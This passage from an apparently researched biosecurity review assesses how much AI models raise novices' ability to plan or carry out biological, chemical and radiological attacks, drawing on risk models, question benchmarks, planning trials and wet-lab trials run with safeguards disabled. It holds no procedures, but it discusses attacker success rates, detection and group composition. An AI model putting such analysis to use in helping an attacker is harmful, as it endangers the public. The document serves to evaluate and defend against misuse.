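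Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what actors can achieve the most. Montague (2023) relied on this point in his reply. He read them as arguing that disgruntled students and amateur biologists, though each a very small threat, together make up most of the danger, and he noted their concession that one much harder step could invalidate that conclusion. Their abstract supports his reading only when the chain of steps is short. The hardest step still matters, because AI has so far helped much more with thinking than with physical work. If physical work is the hardest step for novices, better advice will help them less than the number of remaining steps would suggest.

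### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti tried to estimate real quantities for a chain of this kind. He asked how likely "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, are in any year to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He then asked how that probability would change if AI passed two tests.

Righetti's higher estimate of risk requires two results. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI would have to raise the share of STEM graduates who complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to about 11%. Expert judges would also have to rate the plans that graduates write with AI for the practical side of an attack as satisfactory on average, at 7 out of 9. A positive laboratory trial alone would not justify the higher estimate.

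His formula multiplies five quantities:

yearly chance of an epidemic = A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles, including detection. R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which he put at 20% for everyone. Multiplying the product of these five by the deaths in such an epidemic gives expected deaths per year. The table shows his central estimates before and after AI passes the two tests, with their product in the last row.

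| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

(Righetti's own tables label O as the share who would be caught, but he uses it as the share who succeed.)

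On these figures, people with PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attacks while the work is hard, and about a fifth once AI has made it much easier. The expert-first and novice-first arguments therefore describe successive stages of the same risk.

Righetti estimated that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, gave a median rise in the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered, so their agreement with him is only partly independent. GovAI, the research organisation that published the report, presents the 0.1% and 0.6% on its web page as Righetti's conclusion, but the report attributes them to the reviewers.

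Much of the sevenfold increase comes from changes that neither test would measure. If only the laboratory success of STEM graduates changes, from 1% to 11%, the formula gives a yearly chance of a little under 0.5%, about three times the starting figure. To get the rest of the increase, Righetti assumed that the same AI would double the laboratory success of people with PhDs and raise that of people without STEM degrees tenfold. He also assumed that twice as many people in the two less expert groups would try, because they would know their chances had improved. These assumptions are plausible, but a developer whose laboratory trial produced exactly the result he describes would have evidence for less than half of the increase.

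He left the chance of practical success unchanged, even though one of the tests is about planning. He reasoned that people who can do the laboratory work unaided are unusually able, so they would probably handle the practical obstacles well too. People who can do it only with AI would be more ordinary and would fail more often, but he assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly make up the difference. Without that help, each newly capable person would add less risk than someone who can do the work unaided.

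Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year at the start and from 0.15% to 13% after AI passes the tests, so his central estimate for the later risk, about 1%, is still inside the starting interval. The conversion is still useful because anyone who disputes the result has to say which quantity they would change. Several reviewers did. Both the median expert and the median forecaster thought the chance of an epidemic should differ between types of attacker, whereas Righetti used 20% for all of them. If a trained attacker's release is more likely to spread, experts keep a larger share of the risk than the table shows.

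How to interpret a trial result also depends on how long people would keep trying. From terrorist case studies, surveys and other evidence, Righetti estimated that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who would put in one month, 32% would continue to three months, 16% to six and 8% to a year. In his survey of experts and forecasters, most of the success that respondents expected from unaided STEM graduates came from the few who would work for at least a year. So an AI that helps only very patient novices adds little to the total expected success. To add a lot, it would have to enable people who give up after three to six months to succeed, which is a much harder standard to meet than helping the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 policy, who works for a year.

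### Intent, group size and detection

The invented example assumed 100 *willing* novices per expert, which is a stronger assumption than 100 novices per expert. Righetti thought that people with biology PhDs were ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they are more aware of the possibility and partly because they are more likely to succeed, which makes an attempt more attractive. His figures imply about 13 willing STEM graduates for each willing biology PhD, although STEM graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than 130 to one. With 13 willing novices per expert, novices in the three-step model would account for a little over half of expected successes in year 2, instead of nine tenths.

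The evidence is also weakest on intent. Righetti's interval for people with PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million a year, a hundredfold range. He had to infer rates from a handful of known cases and from other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. If attempts are rare mainly because they are technically difficult, as *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* supposes, then AI will increase the number of people who try as well as the number who succeed, and the two effects will multiply. But easier methods would do little to change the minds of many terrorists, because they want attention for a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and an epidemic could kill their own supporters.

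Righetti left out groups of more than five, reasoning that moderately resourced groups may already be able to succeed, so AI would add less for them. In the assessment he cites most directly, Rose and colleagues (2024) estimated the current chance of success at 0–5% for novices, 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 40–50% for somewhat capable groups. This only partly supports his reasoning, because a group that fails at least half the time still has much to gain from AI. Montague considered small, ideologically motivated organisations the most relevant attackers, because lone individuals lack the resources.

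A group can also have a combination of skills that no single member has. In the three-step model, a novice who draws out 60% of the AI's ability reaches only 8.7% in year 4. If that novice recruits a technician with an expert's physical skill and no other expertise, the pair reaches 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.8, or 23%, and crosses the threshold. Trials that test novices one at a time, or that admit only people with doctorates, would miss such pairs.

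But larger groups are easier to detect. One study that Righetti cites found that lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. He treats the finding cautiously because nobody knows how much illegal activity the lone actors carried out in that time.

The risk of detection also makes speed more valuable. Suppose the police have a 5% chance of discovering a project in any month. A project that takes a year has a 54% chance of escaping discovery, and one that takes three months has an 86% chance. An AI that shortened the work without improving its quality would therefore lead to more completed attacks. A laboratory trial could record the time saved, but its participants don't risk discovery, so their success rate would not show how much the saved time helps an attacker.

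## Computer-based experiments: novices with AI against AI alone

In the three-step model, novices cross the threshold only if they can draw out enough of the AI's ability. The example for that model used an invented figure of 60%, but experiments can measure the real share. When the AI alone outperforms people alone, this share is the synergy ratio S, so an S of 0.6 means people with the AI achieved 60% of what the AI achieved alone.

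### Harmless tasks

Most comparisons of this kind come from harmless tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. ChatGPT had been available for only seven months by the end of that period, so few of the experiments can have involved a modern chatbot.

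The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
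| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. People who were better than the AI gained from working with it, but adding a person lowered the result when the AI was better.

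One team in the collection ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so S was about 0.95. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so S was about 1.11. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

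If that holds for dangerous work, novices with AI will do worse than the AI alone in any field where the AI knows more than they do. The evidence is strongest for tasks where people choose among fixed options. Only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from tasks that involved creating content, and the confidence interval for those effects includes zero. Planning an attack is more like writing than like choosing, so the meta-analysis is weaker evidence about plans than about test questions.

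The experiments also gave people little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (September 2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. The average g against the better of the human alone and the AI alone was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but the intervals are wide enough that feedback might make no difference.

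The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, perhaps because an explanation helps only people who can find out whether it was right. But no experiment in the collection varied feedback directly, and only 24 effects involved both feedback and explanations.

Question-based studies could underestimate a novice who works with an AI for months, because people answering test questions usually get no feedback, whereas a would-be attacker in a laboratory can often see that a step has failed. But laboratory feedback can be slow and hard to interpret, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

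### Medical advice from chatbots

In a large trial of medical advice, people using modern chatbots still did worse than the chatbots alone. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read short medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used search engines or trusted websites.

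The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which puts S below 0.4. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, so the uplift ratio was below 1. The models alone chose the correct response in an average of 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

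The transcripts show where the models lost their advantage. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later.

An even larger loss came afterwards, when people did not use relevant suggestions the models had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

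The comparison favours the models in one respect, because they received the full text of each scenario, while participants had to decide what to tell the models. Doctors had revised that text until the right response was clear. Real patients have no such text, so the 94.9% measures what a model can do once somebody has described the problem well, which is easier than handling the whole consultation alone.

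Participants earned £2.25 each and had little reason to persist, unlike someone determined to cause harm. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether people using them would also do better.

They also tried replacing the participants with an AI that played the patient, which would make human trials unnecessary if it worked. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their performance on a given scenario was also unrelated to real people's performance on it. A developer that tested a weapons threshold with simulated novices could similarly overestimate what real novices can do.

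### Novices and biology questions

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a similar comparison for biology with possible military uses in February 2026. They recruited two groups of novices:

- **Ten people without a STEM background**, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six test sets, switching between working with AI and working without it.
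- **Forty-seven people with STEM backgrounds** who could program in Python. Each typically did one long computing task, either with AI or without it.

Some people in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they probably used AI better than most novices would. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

Novices with AI could use several mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Novices without AI used web search with AI summaries turned off. Experts answered some of the same questions without AI, and the models answered them alone from a single prompt. The table shows scores from the paper's text as shares of full marks, with ratios calculated from them.

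| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – | 5.4 | – |
| Human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average model) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Molecular biology | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 | – | 0.5 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 | – | 0.7 |
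| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | – | 0.278 | – | 0.211 (best model) | – | 1.3 |
| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – | 0.9 | – |
| One biological coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – | 4.7 | – |

AI raised novices' scores on seven of the eight task sets, but on two of them novices with AI scored well below the models alone. On the molecular biology questions, they scored 0.25, about half of the roughly 0.49 they would have scored by copying the model's every answer. On LAB-Bench, they achieved about 70% of the model's score. The invented 60% in the three-step model falls between these two results, and the medical trial's result is well below all three.

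Novices with AI matched the average model on human pathogens, though the best model may still have beaten them. Their only clear win over the best model was on Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence for it is weak. The test had 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and the novices' score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers. Four correct answers would have lowered S from 1.3 to about 1.05. With so few questions, the novices' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 51%.

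Zhang and colleagues attribute this win to the exam's open-ended questions, where going back and forth with a model may help. Leaked answers are another possible explanation. A few participants found questions from the exam in full online, and the researchers then stopped collecting data on it early. They had asked participants not to look at answers, and they argue that people on an hourly wage had little reason to cheat. Participants also found LAB-Bench questions online, but only a few.

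The uplift ratio of 5.4 for virology also depends on very few correct answers. If novices without AI answered each of the 60 questions about once, their score of 0.051 amounts to three correct answers. One more would have lowered the ratio to about 4.2, and one fewer would have raised it to about 8.3. The evidence that novices did better with AI is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the improvement. The virology questions required people to select every correct statement and no incorrect one, and novices with AI came closer to the correct set even when they missed it.

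### The headline figure of 4.16

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is an odds ratio, which is why it exceeds the uplift ratio of about 3.4. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With accuracies of about 5% and 17%, the odds rose from

0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 to 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205,

which is 3.9 times as high with these rounded figures.

The gap between the two ratios is small here because both accuracies are low, but it grows quickly as they rise. A model that raised people's accuracy from 40% to 80% would double it and multiply their odds of a correct answer by six. If a developer set a threshold at fivefold uplift without specifying the measure, that model could fall on either side of it.

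### Why novices fell short of the models

About 81% of the novices with AI asked a model directly for a solution, and about 90% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The novices had more trouble deciding what to believe. About 83% tried to check what the models had told them, and 52% were unsure which model to trust when they compared answers.

Checking an AI's answers normally protects people from its mistakes, but it can introduce new mistakes when the person knows much less than the AI. A novice may reject a correct answer because a web page seems to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suggest that relying too little on AI partly explains the shortfall.

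People were also overconfident in their answers. When novices with AI were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for equally confident novices without it. In a real project, people would have to act on such judgements, and being fully confident in a wrong answer could waste months.

The choice of model may also have mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which became available late. Zhang and colleagues found that this delay had no significant effect on the results. Still, novices have no good way of knowing which model is best at virology, so comparing them with the best model alone puts them at a disadvantage because they have to choose a model first.

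These percentages about behaviour are rough, because Zhang and colleagues classified participants' written notes using AI. It recorded an AI refusal for 22% of the participants who worked without AI. The percentages for people with AI are also consistent with a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the 77 can't all be different people. A participant who struggled with safeguards but didn't write about it would count among the 90%.

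### Unequal tests

On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, novices had up to 90 minutes per question, experts had 15 to 30, and the models had one prompt. The extra time makes it more striking that novices scored below the models, but it also weakens the finding that novices beat experts, who might have done better with 90 minutes. On most of the tests, novices with AI kept improving as they worked, while those without it hardly improved.

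The models and the novices may also have had different answer formats. Zhang and colleagues say that the models had to find every correct statement in a list, but they describe LAB-Bench as a test with one correct option. They describe Humanity's Last Exam as single-choice in one place and short-answer in another. If the models faced a harder format than the novices did, the values of S for those tests are too high.

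The long virology task is the least useful for comparing people with AI. All the human participants received a key scientific paper that the models had to find themselves. The participants' instructions for one part also left out a section worth three of its ten marks, so the researchers graded people and models on different scales. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal, which lowered the models' average.

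The task shows how much uplift depends on what people already have. When given the paper, novices without AI scored 0.582 and novices with AI scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scale AI says in its summary that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of AI. If a model helps novices largely by finding and selecting the right source, measured uplift will be smaller when the control group has a good reading list than when it has to search from scratch.

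The study had few participants, which limits all of its results. Ten people gave all the novice answers to the 206 questions in six of the task sets, so their habits shape those results. About 15 people attempted each of the longer tasks. On the coding task with the largest gap, the scores are consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without it. On another, nobody in either group scored anything.

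### Anthropic's planning trials

A novice attacker would have to do more than answer questions, so several developers and research organisations have asked people to write whole plans. Outside experts grade these plans, but nobody carries them out.

The early trials found little effect. Gupta and colleagues list two, one by RAND and one by OpenAI. In the RAND study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the language models of summer 2023, and RAND found no significant difference. In the OpenAI trial, 50 experts and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4. OpenAI found at most a mild improvement, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

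Anthropic's trials in 2025 gave larger figures. The Future of Life Institute, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, describes groups of 8 to 10 contractors who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

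The uplift ratio was 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Since no plan can score above 100%, a ratio of 2.53 means the group without Claude averaged at most 40%. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could change the ratio a lot. In their later position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues include Anthropic's studies among those with samples that are too small. Participants also had only two days, whereas the attacker described in Anthropic's policy at the time had up to a year.

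These trials had no AI-only group, so the results give U but not S. If Claude alone would have written much better plans than the contractors did with it, a more skilled user could have gotten better plans from the same model, and 2.53 would understate what the model made possible.

### A much larger planning trial

Gupta and colleagues ran the 527-person trial described earlier partly to overcome these problems of size. They divided participants into three groups:

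- **Model from the start.** These people planned for six hours with the model.
- **Web search only.** These people planned for six hours without it.
- **Model on the second day.** These people planned for six hours with web search, then had four more hours to revise their plans with the model.

Each plan's score combined four to six expert ratings. Some graders judged the science, and others, with backgrounds in terrorism research, the military or law enforcement, judged whether the attacker could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped.

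The three groups allow a comparison between planning with AI and using it to improve an existing plan. In the radiological domain, scientific graders gave plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, and revised plans 17%. The revised plans may have scored lower because people who already have a plan keep too much of it. Operational graders, however, rated revised plans higher, at 28% compared with 21% for new ones.

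The revised plans, however, had an advantage unrelated to AI. Participants spent ten hours on them in total, and no group spent the second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may come from four more hours of thought. Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by counting uplift only when it was material in both comparisons. The comparison between people who had the model from the start and people who never had it does not have this flaw.

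The 353 participants with access to the model sent it 27,766 prompts, or about 79 each, and at least 96% of them in every domain received some scientific or technical instruction from it. The researchers detected instruction by searching for keywords, which is a lenient test. The weak plans therefore can't be due to people ignoring the model, although participants may have asked the wrong questions or failed to use the answers.

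The finding of no material uplift in biology seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2.53 and with the large gains on Zhang and colleagues' questions. The models and tasks differed, but part of the conflict comes from the measure. Gupta and colleagues required an increase of at least a tenth of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability. Scientific graders gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the graders had given plans made without it a 0% chance, the increase would have been only 7 points, which is below the minimum.

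So on that measure, the model could have multiplied the chance of success many times without the increase registering. The same is true of the scientific graders' estimates for the nuclear domain, which were 8% to 9%. Under the rule, a model could also register on other measures, such as the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan, but the biological plans did not improve enough on those either. The evidence against a large effect in biology is reasonable, but it can't rule out a large *relative* increase in a small probability, which is what matters most when many people might try.

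Gupta and colleagues also compared the graders' estimates with history. A model met their reliability criterion only if its users' plans were rated at least as likely to succeed as real plots had been. Known plotters had released a chemical agent in about 55% of cases and a radiological one in about 7%. Graders gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of success, far below the historical rate, and the radiological plans 23%, well above it. The criterion therefore sets the lowest threshold for the types of attack that have failed most often, although the radiological plans also had the highest estimated chance of success.

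They excluded people with more training because such people could already plan an attack, so testing them would not show what a model newly makes possible. That fits a threshold written for novices, but it doesn't show whether the same model would have helped a biologist more.

An AI-alone condition would have taken little work to add, since the graders and scoring system were already in place. If the model's own plans had also scored poorly, the limit would have been the model's ability. If they had scored well, the limit would have been the novices' ability to use the model, and better prompting or a simpler interface could have removed that limit without a new model.

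## Laboratory experiments with novices

Participants in the planning trials did not have to carry out their plans. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the research nonprofit Active Site, describes a trial of the physical work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 novices an equipped laboratory and eight weeks to complete tasks that simulated making a virus, using low-risk materials. The full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, appeared in February 2026. One of its senior authors, Luca Righetti, had earlier estimated how the result of such a trial should change the risk of an epidemic.

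### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so many were closer to OpenAI's description of a novice with a relevant background than to the general public.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and 76 to work with the internet only. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off. The internet-only group's devices blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Four people in that group later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

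All participants took four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone through 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff gave them goals but no methods. They had to find out what each piece of equipment did and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

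The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The ratio in the table is the uplift ratio, U.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | U | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
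| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** | **0.24 to 2.62** |

Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five completed them without it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters, and the median forecaster had expected 27% to complete the tasks with AI and 12% without it.

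### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people succeeded, so different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the result. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, U would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to succeed than did. They assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So even if AI had doubled novices' odds of finishing, the trial would probably not have produced a statistically significant result.

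A null result like this one means that the researchers failed to detect an effect. To show that AI makes no important difference, they would need an interval with both ends close to 1. Their interval is consistent with anything from AI cutting success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference between the groups. The interval for that difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. It excludes both the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for and the 10-point rise that Righetti's higher estimate of epidemic risk requires, although he had in mind a longer trial and a more demanding task. Active Site claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the data can support. As in Gupta and colleagues' planning trial,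 a large relative increase in a small probability remains possible.

The evidence that AI helped was clearest for cell culture. The P-value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The researchers tested only for a benefit; a test for a difference in either direction would have given a higher value. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one fairly low P-value is weak evidence.

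After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It gave a U of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. On this estimate, there is about an 86% probability that AI helped on a typical task, but it probably did not triple anyone's chances.

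The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Under a model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People who got further might have finished with more time, and a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks. But in DNA assembly the AI group led at every step except the last, so early progress did not always lead to success.

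### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

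On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, but laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for only three with AI and two without. An expert advised participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what novices can do without human help.

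Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy because most of the control group could finish it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody completes without AI, so that any uplift would stand out. The Active Site trial shows a drawback of this approach: when few people succeed in either group, researchers can detect only a very large effect, and they learn more from the intermediate steps than from the final result.

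They also argue that studies of this kind should describe how people use AI instead of seeking statistical power. Close observation can explain why a person failed, as theirs did, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, and ten people are too few to measure that.

### Tacit skill, wrong answers and video

Models similar to those that raised novices' scores in Zhang and colleagues' study made little measurable difference in the laboratory. One common explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, so a person can read how to handle cells and still contaminate them.

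In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to follow a whole procedure or recognise common failures in weeks to months, and learn to diagnose undocumented failures in years. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a protection, because an attack might need only the basic skills.

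The Active Site trial supports part of Jia and colleagues' case. The researchers had expected novices to find cell culture hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Still, fewer than one in ten participants completed all three core tasks, even though Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Jia and colleagues also point to the large number of students who learn laboratory skills each year, but most of those students have teachers, unlike the trial's participants.

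Wrong advice was another obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little basis for doubting a confident answer. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the right materials.

A later analysis suggests that this mattered more than the original paper implied. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for DNA assembly and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong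 ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) had succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper limit, since nobody knows how the others would have done with a sound approach. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. These counts cover only the AI group, so they explain why people with AI failed but not why they did no better than people without it.

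Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video may teach handling and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Adding video to a chatbot does not necessarily make it more helpful, however. While designing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid that error, but its long answers slowed people down.

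### The missing expert and AI-alone arms

The Active Site trial tested only novices, so it can't show how much of the failure came from inexperience. A group of experts without AI under the same rules would have shown how much came from the time limit and the lack of instructions. A group of experts with AI would have shown whether trained people catch the errors that novices acted on, and whether AI speeds up experts' work. If nearly all experts had finished without AI, the researchers would have had to compare time and attempts instead of success rates.

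The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it measured U but not S. Such an arm would have required automated equipment for the physical work. But people chose materials on a computer, so the researchers could have given each model the full description of that task and counted how often it chose correctly. This would have shown whether the errors came mainly from the models or from how novices used them.

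### Newer models or more practised users

Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to help more. They report that 2026 models handle badly written prompts better and no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the transcripts.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of what better advice could have done for DNA assembly. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the group's 77 people would have finished, or 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so U would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85. That would be a substantial improvement, but the estimate uses the most favourable success rate, and about two thirds of the group would still not have finished.

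Developers are also testing models on material closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The tasks test AI alone, so a high score would not show that a novice could describe a failed experiment to the model or carry out its suggested fix.

Righetti, writing for METR (2026), emphasises that a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and people's skill in using it, and that people may need longer than eight weeks to learn that skill. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model easier to use.

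The data on how much people used AI are inconclusive. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success in cell culture, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple link between using AI more and doing better. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit, and the interval for heavier use is wide, from odds of success about 30% lower to odds 2.7 times as high.

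A new trial could separate the two explanations by varying both the models and the amount of training. By early November 2026, nobody had published a repeat with that year's models. Active Site plans to run the trial again and thinks the method could be extended to people such as PhD students. After learning the first result, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

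The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, according to METR, so adding another model for the same participants to use is fairly easy. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if a trial later finds a large effect.

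## Trials with trained biologists

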